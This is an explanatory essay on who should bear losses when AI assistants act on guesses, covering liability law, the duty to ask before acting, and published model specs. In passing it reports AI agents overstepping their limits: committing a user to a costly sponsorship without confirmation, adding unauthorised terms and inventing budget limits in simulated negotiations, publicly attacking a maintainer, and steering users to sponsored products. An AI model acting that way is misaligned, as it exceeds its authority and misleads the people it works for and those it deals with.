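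Deciding who is to blame doesn't settle who should pay. A provider may be the best party to pay for a rare mistake that it could not reasonably have prevented, because it can insure against such losses and spread the cost over all its users. The public seems to make a similar distinction. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines, but expected developers to pay more. Matthias also noted that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can share the cost through taxes and insurance.

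Blame still affects payment wherever a jury divides the fault, because the court converts the jury's percentages into money. Nguyen and colleagues showed their mock jurors this conversion as they entered their final figures. Some jurors also learned of rules under which one more percentage point of fault could leave the victim with nothing or make the company liable for the user's share. Those jurors moved their figures across such a threshold in only 10 of 258 judgments, so a juror who blames the user too much probably won't correct the figure after seeing its effect on payment.

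## How should the loss be divided between user and provider?

When a user and a provider dispute who should pay for a bad guess, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, bars both from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the restaurant owner in the mock-jury story lived in California, he could not excuse himself to his neighbour by saying that the AI system deleted the orders on its own initiative.

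Defendants can still make most other arguments under the act, and can present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was at fault. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that the bill would keep such evidence out of court, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The committee found no defendant who had won by blaming the AI, and cited Air Canada's failed argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.

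If an assistant bought eggs for a Californian who wanted only a price comparison, the state's AB 316 would bar the provider from blaming the assistant's autonomy. The provider could still argue that the user never told the assistant not to buy. As Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, AB 316 does not create strict liability (liability without proof of fault).

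*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, argues that existing law holds people responsible for what AI systems do. Courts infer a person's intent from conduct, and they attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore treat the AI as "the means of attribution, not its target", and think a court can decide whom to attribute its conduct to without deciding whether it is a legal person.

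They also ran 100 simulated negotiations in which two AI agents bargained over a software licence. Every session ended in agreement, typically in less than half the rounds allowed. The agents added terms that were not in their instructions and invented budget limits as a bargaining tactic. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiment with little human direction, and the setting was artificial. Still, the result suggests that a provider should expect a negotiating agent to close deals on terms its user never discussed.

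### Should the user pay?

The best argument for making the user pay is that the user chose to delegate. Gervais and Nay apply the agency-law principle that someone who gives an agent discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it. On this view, users accept more risk when they give the assistant more freedom, for example by telling it to "negotiate the best available terms", which leaves the terms up to the assistant.

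Gervais and Nay support this by pointing out that the party who deploys an AI system usually understands it better than the other party to the deal. That is a good reason to favour the seller over the user, but it does not help a provider in a dispute with the user, because the provider knows the assistant better than the user does. Gervais and Nay would also divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users according to what each decides.

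*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* also assigns responsibility to the user, but on different grounds. It uses Promise Theory, a way of modelling systems whose parts make their own decisions. Under its "Downstream Principle", whoever accepts a service is responsible for choosing to rely on it. The user is at the end of the chain and so has "the final responsibility for using the entire chain of service". But the same sentence gives the AI agent the responsibility to "shield the end user from harm", and the paper makes the agent's owner responsible for the agent. This supports holding users responsible for choosing to use an assistant, but not for every guess it makes.

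Often only the user knows whether an unstated preference was real. If providers had to refund every purchase that went against one, a user who regretted a hotel booking could claim a refund by saying they had always disliked the hotel.

### Should the provider pay?

The provider controls the safeguards and can see failures across all its users, while each user sees only their own. If the provider had to pay for all of the assistant's wrong guesses, it would have a strong reason to reduce them.

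This rule would also save users from having to prove what went wrong inside the system. Gervais and Nay think proving a specific careless act will often be unrealistic when a system is opaque and widely used. They suggest compulsory insurance, shared compensation funds or enterprise liability, under which a business pays for the harm its activities cause. The law professor David Vladeck, whom Yao cites, went further in 2014 and argued that strict liability may be the only stable rule for advanced AI.

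If the provider gave every disappointed user a full refund, it would pass the cost on through its prices, so users who write careful instructions would pay for the mistakes of those who don't. Users would also have less reason to mention a budget if the provider refunded anything above it. These are good objections, but they are weaker when the assistant does something nearly every user would refuse.

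### Dividing the loss by fault

Comparative fault lets a court split the loss between user and provider. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person's own carelessness caused them. Since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), the state's courts have reduced damages in proportion to the injured person's fault, so a user who is 60% at fault for a $1,000 loss can recover $400. Most other states allow no recovery once the injured person's share of the fault reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%.

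Yao's framework tries to make this division less arbitrary. A court would look at the particular step that caused the harm and ask four questions, which it could answer from the interaction log:

1. Did the user set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the assistant's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
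4. Did the assistant take a high-risk step without confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects a third party, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's ordinary environment.

Yao calls a harmful step "autonomous drift" if nothing connects it to the user's goal, and compares it to an employee abandoning a delivery round to run a personal errand. An employer is not normally liable for harm caused on that errand. By analogy, the user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

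Yao compares an assistant that pursues the user's goal in an unauthorised way to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor chooses the result and leaves the methods to the contractor, and is generally not liable if those methods injure others.

In the Davos case, the agent did not drift, because the sponsorship was a means of reaching the goal Sebastian Heyneman had set. The third question depends on what permissions he had given. The fourth is easier, because agreeing to pay 24,000 francs had obvious legal consequences and nobody asked him to confirm it.

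Yao concludes that a general request for meetings or a speaking slot should not authorise a five-figure commitment. The loss would therefore fall first on the companies that left the agent unrestricted, including any that supplied its tools. It would fall on Heyneman only if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority.

### Does the comparison with contractors work?

The result is sensible, but the contractor rule is a poor way to reach it. If a roofer carelessly drops a tile on a passer-by, the rule generally protects the homeowner who hired the roofer from the passer-by's claim. But if the roofer fits tiles in the wrong colour, whether the roofer owes the homeowner anything depends on their contract and on whether the roofer took reasonable care, not on the contractor rule.

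Heyneman's payment of nearly 4,000 euros is more like the wrong tiles, because the loss was his own. The rule would not have protected him from the businessman's demand either, because that was a contract claim, not an injury claim. Lawyers and brokers are often independent contractors, but they can still bind their clients to deals they have authority to make.

The comparison also leaves nobody to pay for the loss, because the contractor is software. Yao therefore likens the developer to someone who equipped a contractor with dangerous tools and set no limits on their use. But a homeowner can recover from the shop that sold a roofer a ladder only by showing that the ladder was defective or the shop was careless. A user in Heyneman's position would likewise have to show that the software was defective or the developer was careless, and would then face the rule against recovering pure economic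 loss.

It would be simpler to treat the provider as the contractor and ask whether a competent firm hired to arrange meetings would have committed its client to a sponsorship without checking. It almost certainly would not have, so this approach leads to Yao's verdict without having to consider injured outsiders.

The contractor rule could also reward users for giving vague instructions. A client who controls the methods less is less liable, so a user who supervises each step could bear more liability than one who gives a short instruction and leaves the assistant unsupervised. For Gervais and Nay, by contrast, a broad instruction puts more risk on the user. Yao partly corrects for the incentive to be vague by assigning some fault to users who knowingly give blanket authority.

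The rule fits better when the victim is an outsider, such as the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post. Even then, Yao doesn't automatically excuse the operator, whose liability would depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs.

### When several companies shape one assistant

"The provider" may be several firms. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe an assistant's behaviour as the joint product of the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer of the surrounding software and the user. The suppliers of the assistant's tools also affect its behaviour. AB 316 lets each firm argue that the others were at fault.

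A user can rarely tell why an assistant produced a harmful output. Cheong and colleagues note that the cause could be too little testing, a risk the company knew about, or a deliberate trade-off to prevent some greater harm. These look much the same to anyone without the internal logs and the developer's instructions to the model. The researchers suggest strict liability for certain kinds of harm, and shifting the burden of proof to defendants when they control the evidence.

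Joint liability would also help, because it lets an injured person collect the full amount owed from any one of the responsible firms, which can then claim contributions from the rest. California limited joint liability in 1986, but only for losses such as pain and suffering. Joint liability still applies to lost money, so a user with a valid claim against several firms would not have to work out each one's share.

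When a user leaves a preference unstated, an assistant may act on a company's interests instead. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. If a deployer's instructions steer an assistant towards a sponsor's hotel, the deployer should pay for any resulting loss, because a user who says nothing about hotels hasn't agreed to let the deployer choose one for its own benefit.

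### Who could have avoided the loss most cheaply?

Law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should aim to reduce the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them. One way is to put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff described this as choosing the party best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison.

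Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant to book a hotel, and ten of them refuse to stay with a particular chain. Each of the ten could say so in about ten seconds, or less than two minutes in total. If the assistant instead asked everyone about hotel chains, answering at ten seconds each would take users nearly 28 hours in total. The ten users can therefore prevent the unwanted bookings with the least effort.

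Now suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 would refuse a hotel an hour away from their conference. Saying so would take them 25 hours in total, and they would have to do it again for the next trip. The provider could build a distance check into the assistant once, so here the provider is the cheapest avoider.

This assumes that users know what to mention. A traveller may have dozens of dislikes, from shared bathrooms to hotels above nightclubs, and cannot predict which will matter. Listing them all would take much longer than ten seconds. The assistant only has to deal with the hotel it is about to book, and it could show the user the name, location and cancellation terms so that the user can object first. If the user could not have foreseen the problem, the provider may be the cheapest avoider even when the preference is unusual.

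### Who should have spoken up?

A legal default is a rule that applies when a contract doesn't cover a point. The obvious choice is the rule most people would have wanted. In an influential 1989 article, the law professors Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes instead choose a default that the better-informed party would dislike. That party then has a reason to negotiate a different term, and in doing so reveals what it knows. Ayres and Gertner called these rules "penalty defaults", and they are also known as information-forcing defaults.

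One of their main examples was *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A steam engine's crankshaft broke at a flour mill in Gloucester, and the owners sent it by carrier to engineers in Greenwich as a pattern for a new one. The carrier negligently delayed it by several days. The owners had no spare shaft, so the mill stood idle, and they sued for the lost profit.

The Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial and held that the jury should not consider those profits. A party who breaks a contract owes compensation for losses that arise naturally from the breach, or that both sides could reasonably have had in mind when they made the contract. Most millers who sent off a broken shaft would not lose all their production, because they might have a spare. In the court's view, the owners had not told the carrier about their special circumstances. The published summary says the owners' servant told the carrier's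 clerk that the mill was stopped, but the judgment treats the carrier as knowing only that the owners were millers and the shaft was broken.

The rule gives customers with unusually high stakes a reason to tell the carrier, which can then take more care, charge more or refuse the job. If the carrier had to cover losses it wasn't warned about, it would raise its price for everyone, and customers with ordinary packages would help pay for losses like the mill's.

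*Hadley* is most relevant when an ordinary mistake causes a special loss. Suppose an assistant carelessly books a flight for the wrong day, and the user misses a meeting worth $50,000 that they never mentioned. Even if the provider has broken its contract, the user could probably recover only ordinary losses under *Hadley*, such as the cost of a new ticket. The case is less helpful for unstated preferences, because it limits damages for a breach but does not determine whether a breach occurred. An assistant that books a decent hotel from a chain the user never said they disliked may not have done anything wrong.

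The reasoning behind the rule still applies, but sometimes the provider is better informed than the user. A user who asks for a hotel near a conference may not know that the assistant is about to choose one an hour away. Making the provider bear this loss by default would encourage it to have the assistant show the location first.

Ayres and Gertner were particularly concerned with people who keep quiet to gain an advantage, such as a miller who hides the urgency of a delivery to avoid paying a higher price. Users rarely gain anything by hiding a dislike of a hotel chain, and most don't think to mention it. A provider has more to gain from silence, since a product that keeps asking for approval looks less capable than one that finishes the job without asking. Penalty defaults therefore make more sense when applied to providers than to ordinary users. The exception is a user who is vague on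 purpose, like the restaurant owner who wanted more five-star reviews.

### One $1,000 booking under each rule

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel for a conference and lets it use a saved card. Without a confirmation step, it pays $1,000 for a non-refundable room. The user refuses to stay there and books another hotel. The booking could have gone wrong in three ways:

- **Unusual preference:** The user dislikes the hotel's chain but has never said so.
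- **Common preference:** The hotel is an hour from the conference, although there were suitable rooms nearby.
- **Remembered preference:** The user dislikes the chain and told the assistant so in March. The assistant stored this in its memory.

The table shows how much of the $1,000 the user would bear if the hotel can keep the money and neither the provider's terms nor the rule on pure economic loss blocks a claim. The fault percentages are illustrative. The user has 60% of the fault in the first version, for not mentioning the chain, and 10% in the other two, for giving the assistant free use of a card.

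| Rule | Unusual preference | Common preference | Remembered preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user pays | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The provider pays | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Yao's framework | Probably $0, unless the user knowingly gave blanket authority | The same | The same |
| Comparative fault in California | $600 | $100 | $100 |
| Comparative fault in a state with a 50% threshold | $1,000 | $100 | $100 |
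| Cheapest avoider | $1,000 if the user could have foreseen the problem | $0 | $0 |
| Information-forcing default | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

The first two rules don't depend on what anyone knew. Yao's four questions don't distinguish between the three versions either, because none of them concerns how common the preference was or whether the assistant had a record of it. A court could consider those facts only when dividing the fault.

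The last two rules do distinguish between the three versions, much as the older law on human agents does in the case of the menagerie owner who disliked snakes. This agreement is a good argument for treating the versions differently, because the rules and the older law rest on different reasoning.

An unusual preference is the hardest case. The user could have named the hotel chain in a few words, but the provider was also careless if it let the assistant make a $1,000 non-refundable payment without showing the user what it was buying. Comparative fault can reflect both failures. The user's share should be smaller if they had no reason to expect the chain to come up, for example because it had only just opened a hotel in the city.

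In the third version, the provider can't fairly complain that the user said nothing, because it offered a memory so that users would not have to repeat themselves. But a stored note can be ambiguous. "I hated that place" could mean the whole chain or one noisy room. The note may also be out of date, or the assistant may have recorded its own suggestion as the user's preference, as often happened in the memory experiment. If the note was ambiguous, the assistant should at least have mentioned it before paying. A user who had seen a mistaken note and left it there would deserve more of the blame.

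### The log as evidence

In practice, how the loss is divided depends on what each side can prove. Yao would make the interaction log the main evidence. In the Davos case, the log would include Heyneman's instruction, the agent's searches and messages, the negotiation, the payment terms, any approvals, and any warnings the software displayed.

In the hotel booking example, if the log shows that the search results listed the hotel's distance from the conference, the assistant had the fact it needed. For the remembered dislike, the log could show whether the assistant never checked its memory, checked and found nothing, or found the note and booked the chain anyway. The difference matters when one firm supplies the memory and another supplies the model. For the unusual preference, the log would show only that the user had said nothing about the chain, so the user would need other evidence that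 the dislike was real, such as years of bookings elsewhere.

Courts should be careful with the model's written reasoning. Yao includes it in the log, but Cheong and colleagues cite research showing that such reasoning doesn't reliably explain how a model reached its answer. A note that "the user probably won't mind" doesn't prove that this was why the assistant made the booking, but it does show that the system generated text expressing doubt, which the provider could have designed it to act on. Records of searches, payments and approvals are stronger evidence because they show what the software did.

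The provider usually controls the log and is the party most likely to lose because of it, a conflict of interest that Yao acknowledges. When a log is missing or selective, Yao would let courts treat the gap as evidence of a defective design, assume that the missing records would have hurt the provider's case, or make the provider prove it was not at fault. Gervais and Nay similarly support adverse inferences against defendants who can't reconstruct what their systems did.

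American courts cannot always go that far under current rules. A federal judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party intended to keep them from the other side. The rule covers only records the party should have preserved for a lawsuit it faced or could expect. A provider that never recorded memory lookups, or routinely deleted the records before anyone complained, would usually avoid this penalty. Users should therefore complain quickly, ask the provider in writing to keep the log, and save their own copy of the conversation.

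Better logs would also help careful providers. Lee and colleagues advise companies to keep records of the limits on an agent's authority, its tests, its approval steps and its exact configuration at the time of the incident. Cheong and colleagues add that logs should show which company shaped the assistant's behaviour at each stage, and where a provider's rules or incentives overrode the user's goals. They note that companies currently design logs to find bugs rather than to decide who was responsible.

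Keeping a full log of everything an assistant does puts users' privacy at risk, because the log can contain private messages, travel plans and payment details. A provider could reduce this risk by keeping full records only for purchases, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse, and only for as long as users can realistically bring a claim.

People who run OpenClaw on their own computers may hold the only complete log. If one of them deletes it after the agent harms someone else, a court has as much reason to be suspicious as if a company had deleted it.

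## When should an assistant have to ask?

An assistant should have to ask when the expected loss from a wrong guess is greater than the burden of asking. The law already applies a rougher version of this rule to people who act for others. A bank that can see an instruction is unclear should usually clarify it before paying, but it must carry out a clear one. Brokers and lawyers have wider duties and must sometimes find out what a client wants even when nothing looks wrong.

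### Unclear and clear orders to a bank

Under *Ireland v Livingston*, an agent who honestly and reasonably picks one of two meanings of an ambiguous instruction is not at fault. But it can be unreasonable to pick one without asking, as Lord Leggatt explained in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). He quoted an earlier judge, Robert Goff, who said that an agent faced with an obvious ambiguity may well have to ask the principal, "if time permits". Goff added that modern communications make asking easier. An AI assistant can usually message its user in seconds.

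Goff made this remark in the Court of Appeal's *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). The case concerned a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. Indian buyers had bought cloves from sellers in Singapore and then learned that the ship and its cargo had been lost. European Asian Bank sent the documents to the issuing bank to ask whether it would accept them, and paid out a large sum after receiving messages that it would be repaid when the credit fell due. The issuing bank later refused to pay, alleging fraud by the seller, but the court held it to its messages and gave judgment without a full trial, according to Swarb's summary. European Asian Bank was protected because it had asked the issuing bank and could prove what the answer was.

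An agent doesn't have to ask about every untidy document. In *Credit Agricole Indosuez v Muslim Commercial Bank* (2000), a letter of credit marked the documents required for payment with crosses. One of 18 "special conditions" elsewhere in the letter told the seller to send several other papers by courier, including a certificate of origin. Credit Agricole accepted the seller's documents without those papers, but the issuing bank rejected the documents. The case note *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits* describes how the Court of Appeal held that the rejection was wrongful and ruled against the bank that had issued the muddled letter.

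Judges can agree that there is a duty to ask and still disagree about when it arises. In a 1926 case that Leggatt discusses, a customer telegraphed his bank to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal thought the bank should have noticed the likely mistake and asked. The House of Lords accepted that a bank owes such a duty but held that this bank had not breached it.

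The customer's instructions in *Philipp* were clear. Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Barclays phoned her before each of the two payments, and she confirmed both. The Supreme Court held that when a customer personally gives a clear instruction, the bank must carry it out promptly and need not consider whether it is wise. Refusing would normally be a breach of contract.

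An exception may apply when the agent knows something the principal doesn't. Leggatt discussed an Australian judge's example of a carrier who has orders to leave goods on a factory's loading platform and arrives to find the factory on fire. The judge thought a bank should not follow an order if a reasonable banker would find it obvious that the customer, knowing what the bank knows, would not want the order followed. Leggatt left open whether this is the right test. He noted that it could not have helped Mrs Philipp before the police warned the bank, because she already knew the amounts and the destination.

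This exception could matter more for AI assistants than for banks, because assistants discover so much while working. A user who names a hotel and a date has given a clear order. If the assistant then reads that the hotel will have no hot water that week, it should tell the user before booking.

Bergson (2026), in *Tacking fraud*, stresses that English law imposes no general duty to investigate. Ian Bergson was one of Barclays' barristers in *Philipp*, so he is not a neutral observer, but recent decisions support him. In *Giwa v JNFX* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that someone dealing with an agent must make inquiries only if they have reason to believe the agent lacks authority. In a 2015 case about banks that receive stolen money, the Privy Council said that a mere possibility of wrongdoing is not reason enough, but that a bank must ask about a serious possibility even if wrongdoing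 is unlikely. By that standard, an assistant with a one-in-five chance of booking the wrong hotel would probably have to ask.

A British court could apply these cases to an AI provider with little adjustment. Leggatt based the bank's duty to clarify on the ordinary duty of reasonable care and skill, including under section 49 of the Consumer Rights Act, which also covers AI services sold to consumers. He explained that this duty applies only where the contract leaves the supplier some latitude. An assistant told to "find me a hotel" has a great deal of latitude, unlike a bank carrying out a payment order, which has very little.

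The user's remedy would be weaker than a bank customer's, though. A bank that acts on an obviously ambiguous order without clarifying it also acts outside its authority, so it cannot take the money from the customer's account. An AI provider usually doesn't hold the user's money, so the user would have to claim damages and show that asking would have prevented the loss.

### Professionals who have to find out

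If a duty to ask arises only from facts an agent already knows, the agent can avoid the duty by not looking for more. The rules for brokers and lawyers partly close this gap.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American stockbrokers. Under its Rule 2111, a broker who recommends an investment must have a reasonable basis for believing that it suits the customer. The broker must make a reasonable effort to learn the customer's age, finances, tax status, goals, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk, and can skip one of these only with a documented reason to think it irrelevant. Since 2020, the federal Regulation Best Interest has imposed a similar duty for recommendations to retail customers.

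Rule 2111 applies to recommendations. If a customer calls and orders 100 shares in a named company, the broker can generally just buy them, much as Barclays could just send the money. The duty depends on who makes the choice. An assistant that pays a particular invoice is in the bank's position, while one that chooses a hotel is closer to a broker making a recommendation, so it has less excuse for knowing nothing about the traveller. The comparison has limits, because people don't want to complete a questionnaire before every small purchase.

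Lawyers have to consult clients as the work goes on. Under Rule 1.2 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adapted, the client decides the objectives and whether to settle a case, and the lawyer may take steps that the client has impliedly authorised. Rule 1.4 requires the lawyer to consult the client reasonably about how to reach the objectives. According to an official comment, whether this must happen before the lawyer acts depends on how important the step is and how feasible it is to reach the client, so a lawyer in the middle of a trial may have to decide alone.

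Another comment says that clients usually leave technical and tactical matters to their lawyers, while lawyers usually defer to clients about expense and harm to third persons. This division is sensible for AI assistants too. Sebastian Heyneman could leave the wording of emails to his agent, but the 24,000 francs was a question of expense. A lawyer negotiating for him could not have accepted the sponsorship without calling him or having his permission in advance.

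### What a question is worth

Decision theory gives a more exact rule, which is to ask when the expected gain from knowing the answer exceeds the cost of asking. Let *θ* stand for what the user actually wants, *a* for an action the assistant could take, and *U*(*a*, *θ*) for how good that action would be for the user. If *c* is the cost of the question, the assistant should ask when:

E[max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *θ*)] − max over *a* of E[*U*(*a*, *θ*)] > *c*

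E means the average over everything the user might want, weighted by how likely each possibility is. The first term is the average result if the assistant learns what the user wants before choosing. The second is the best average result it can get by guessing. If every possible answer would lead to the same action, the two terms are equal and asking would not improve the result, however uncertain the assistant is.

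For a simple guess, an assistant should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the value of the attention the user would spend answering. Suppose an assistant is about to book a non-refundable room, and there is a 20% chance that the user would refuse it. A wrong booking would cost $300, and answering a question would take $5 worth of the user's attention. The expected loss from guessing is 0.2 × $300 = $60, so the assistant should ask. It should guess only if the chance of error is below $5 ÷ $300, or about 1.7%.

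Now suppose the assistant can book a refundable room instead. The result depends on what the user pays for that flexibility.

| What the assistant does | Expected cost to the user |
|---|---|
| Books the non-refundable room without asking | 0.2 × $300 = $60 |
| Asks, then books the right room | $5 |
| Books a room with a $20 cancellation fee, without asking | 0.2 × $20 = $4 |
| Pays $20 extra for free cancellation, without asking | $20 |

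If the user pays the $20 only on cancelling, the assistant should book without asking. If the user pays it whether or not they cancel, it is better to ask first. But when nobody can reach the user in time, paying the $20 is much better than risking the $300.

All this assumes that the user notices a bad booking before the deadline. If they notice only half the time, the expected cost of the room with the cancellation fee rises from $4 to $32, and the assistant should ask. Users can't cancel a bad booking they don't know about, so an assistant that doesn't ask should at least report clearly what it did.

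### Horvitz's assistant and Learned Hand's barge

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated how likely they were to want help scheduling a meeting. It could open the calendar and draft an appointment, ask first, or do nothing. The paper's 12 principles include weighing benefits and drawbacks under uncertainty, using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties, and limiting the harm from poor guesses.

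He showed that asking is best when the chance that the user wants the action is neither very low nor very high. Geoffrey Fowler's request to find cheap eggs is an example. Suppose that buying the eggs saves $10 worth of effort for a user who wants them bought, an unwanted purchase costs $31 and a question costs $1. If the chance that the user wants a purchase is below 10%, the assistant should only report the prices. If it is above about 97%, the assistant should buy. Between these figures it should ask, and the chance in Fowler's case surely falls between them.

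Judge Learned Hand used similar arithmetic to define negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the man in charge of it was away for 21 hours. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the seriousness of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. In the hotel example, B is the $5 cost of asking and P × L is $60.

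Hand considered whether someone should routinely be aboard during working hours. A court should likewise judge a provider's design by its results over many bookings, not by one unlucky guess. Over 1,000 bookings like this one, asking would take $5,000 worth of users' attention and save them $60,000.

The barge's owner would have paid for the precaution but also stood to lose its own barge, so it had a reason to take care. An assistant's provider, by contrast, has little direct financial reason to get the balance right, because the user bears both the $5 and the $300 unless the law shifts the loss to the provider. American juries also rarely hear Hand's formula, since judges usually just ask them what a reasonable person would have done.

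### What should trigger a question?

An assistant can't calculate this reliably, because it has to estimate *p* and may overlook something the user cares about. In the shopping tests by Shimizu and colleagues, models often recorded that product information was missing but bought the product anyway. Designers need warning signs that software can detect more easily, and they can use the formula to choose them.

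Irreversibility matters because *L* is the cost of correcting a mistake. A misplaced folder takes a minute to move back, but deleting the only copy can destroy everything in it. Large payments also raise *L*. If the Davos sponsorship would have cost Heyneman $31,000 and a question would have cost him $5, guessing made sense only if the agent's chance of being wrong was below 1 in 6,200. Even if waking him had cost $100, the agent would have needed to be more than 99.6% sure.

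Effects on other people belong in *L* too, but the user's approval doesn't fully address them. The restaurant owner in the mock-jury story might have approved if the AI system had asked to delete his neighbour's orders. An assistant should therefore ask the user before such an act, but it should not treat the user's permission as the neighbour's.

*p* is higher when an instruction has several plausible readings. If a user says "delete the old one" and there are four old ones, a random guess is wrong three times out of four. As in the burning factory example, an assistant should also ask when it learns something the user probably didn't know when giving the instruction, such as the hotel's distance from the conference.

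None of these signs alone should always trigger a question. A weekly grocery order spends money, but the assistant may have good evidence that the user wants it. The case for asking is strongest when an ambiguous request could lead to an irreversible act.

For the most serious acts, a fixed rule is safer than an estimate. Bergson describes a precedent in English banking law. When someone guarantees another person's debt for non-commercial reasons, such as a wife guaranteeing her husband's loan, the bank must take set steps to reduce the risk that the guarantor is acting under pressure. It doesn't have to judge how likely pressure is in that relationship. A provider could similarly require approval for every permanent deletion of files the assistant did not create, every payment above a limit the user has chosen, and every message that commits the user to a contract. This would produce some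 unnecessary questions but would not depend on a model's confidence in its own guess.

### Asking what the user wants and showing what will happen

Clarifying questions and confirmation steps prevent different mistakes. An assistant asks a clarifying question, such as "Do you need to be able to cancel?", to fill a gap before it has settled on an action. It asks for confirmation later, when it is ready to act, by describing what it will do, as in "Book the Grand for $300, non-refundable, an hour from the conference?"

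An assistant can ask about a gap in its instructions only if it notices the gap, and as the AM-Bench results showed, agents rarely notice a missing restriction. A confirmation step works even when the assistant has noticed nothing, because the user can spot the problem in the plan. It can also catch execution errors that no question about the user's wishes would reveal, such as a command aimed at the wrong folder.

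A confirmation step relies on the user to understand the plan. In Philipp v Barclays, Mrs Philipp confirmed two payments to fraudsters because she believed their story, and the amounts and account details that Barclays checked with her were the ones she expected. The assistant's description of its plan therefore has to include the fact most likely to change the user's mind, such as which files a deletion would remove.

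If a request has several plausible meanings, the assistant should ask which one the user intended, because asking the user to approve one interpretation hides the others. If the meaning is clear but the action is costly or permanent, the assistant should show the user its plan before acting. Many tasks need both the question and the plan, and the assistant can often combine them in one message.

### What "don't ask me again" should cover

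A user who clicks "don't ask me again" after a fifth identical grocery order shows the provider that, for this user, *c* is high compared with the risk of a wrong grocery order. The click isn't evidence about *L* for acts the user wasn't thinking about. Suppose this user would now pay $20 to avoid a question, up from $5. A 2% chance of a wrong $40 grocery order is an expected loss of only 80 cents, so the assistant should place the order without asking. The hotel booking still carries an expected loss of $60, so even this user would gain from a question about it.

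A waiver should therefore cover acts of the same kind, at about the same cost and with the same sort of seller. It should not extend to a new kind of commitment, a permanent deletion or an act that harms someone else. It should also lapse when circumstances change. Similarly, the lawyers' rules let a client authorise specific steps in advance, and the lawyer can rely on that permission unless circumstances change materially or the client withdraws it.

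Some users should be able to waive more of an assistant's duty to ask than others. FINRA lets a large institution take responsibility for judging whether an investment suits it, if the broker reasonably believes the institution can do so and the institution affirms that it is using its own judgment. An ordinary customer can't release a broker from the duty in this way. A software firm with a disposable test machine is like the institution, while a hobbyist with one laptop is more like the ordinary customer. A provider that offers both the same setting to stop the assistant from asking should make the hobbyist's version narrower or explain in beginner's terms what the agent could delete.

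A user can waive being asked only when the possible loss is his own. The restaurant owner can therefore risk his own website, but he has no right to risk his neighbour's records.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its rules for agents date from September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no later change to the rules on asking, though the most recent update, in August 2026, also included unspecified small changes.

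The Spec uses much the same test as the formula. A model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking, and should check the context and trusted sources before it asks. It may take steps that are logically necessary for the request without waiting for approval, but should confirm before doing anything the request doesn't clearly imply. Under this rule, an agent asked to find cheap eggs should not buy them without checking.

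For longer tasks, OpenAI requires a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy". The scope defines which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, when it must stop and ask, and when its permission expires. The assistant may not go beyond the scope even if that seems to be in the user's interest. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London without giving a budget. The assistant proposes limits, including $4,000 in total and a preference for non-stop flights, and asks whether they are right. It has guessed both preferences, but the user can correct them before it books anything.

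OpenAI's service terms make users responsible for setting clear instructions and limits, but in this example the Spec has the assistant suggest the limits. A user who suffered a loss could cite the Spec as evidence of what a careful provider would design. But the Spec isn't a promise about how any product will behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow it.

OpenAI's rules also differ in strength. Those on scope and side effects are at the "root" level, which neither users nor developers can override. The rule on clarifying questions is only a "guideline", which context alone can override. A shopping app could therefore tell the model not to bother customers, which would suppress many useful questions without breaking any rule. The root-level rules should still prevent the worst results, but OpenAI also lets a product's design establish the scope. If an app includes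 unrestricted use of a saved card, a user who never saw that setting has probably not "mutually understood" it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgment. Its main writers, Askell and Carlsmith, compare Claude to an experienced professional trusted to work without a checklist. They want it to look past the literal instruction to the user's deeper interests and intentions. The constitution also tells Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and to take special care before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile.

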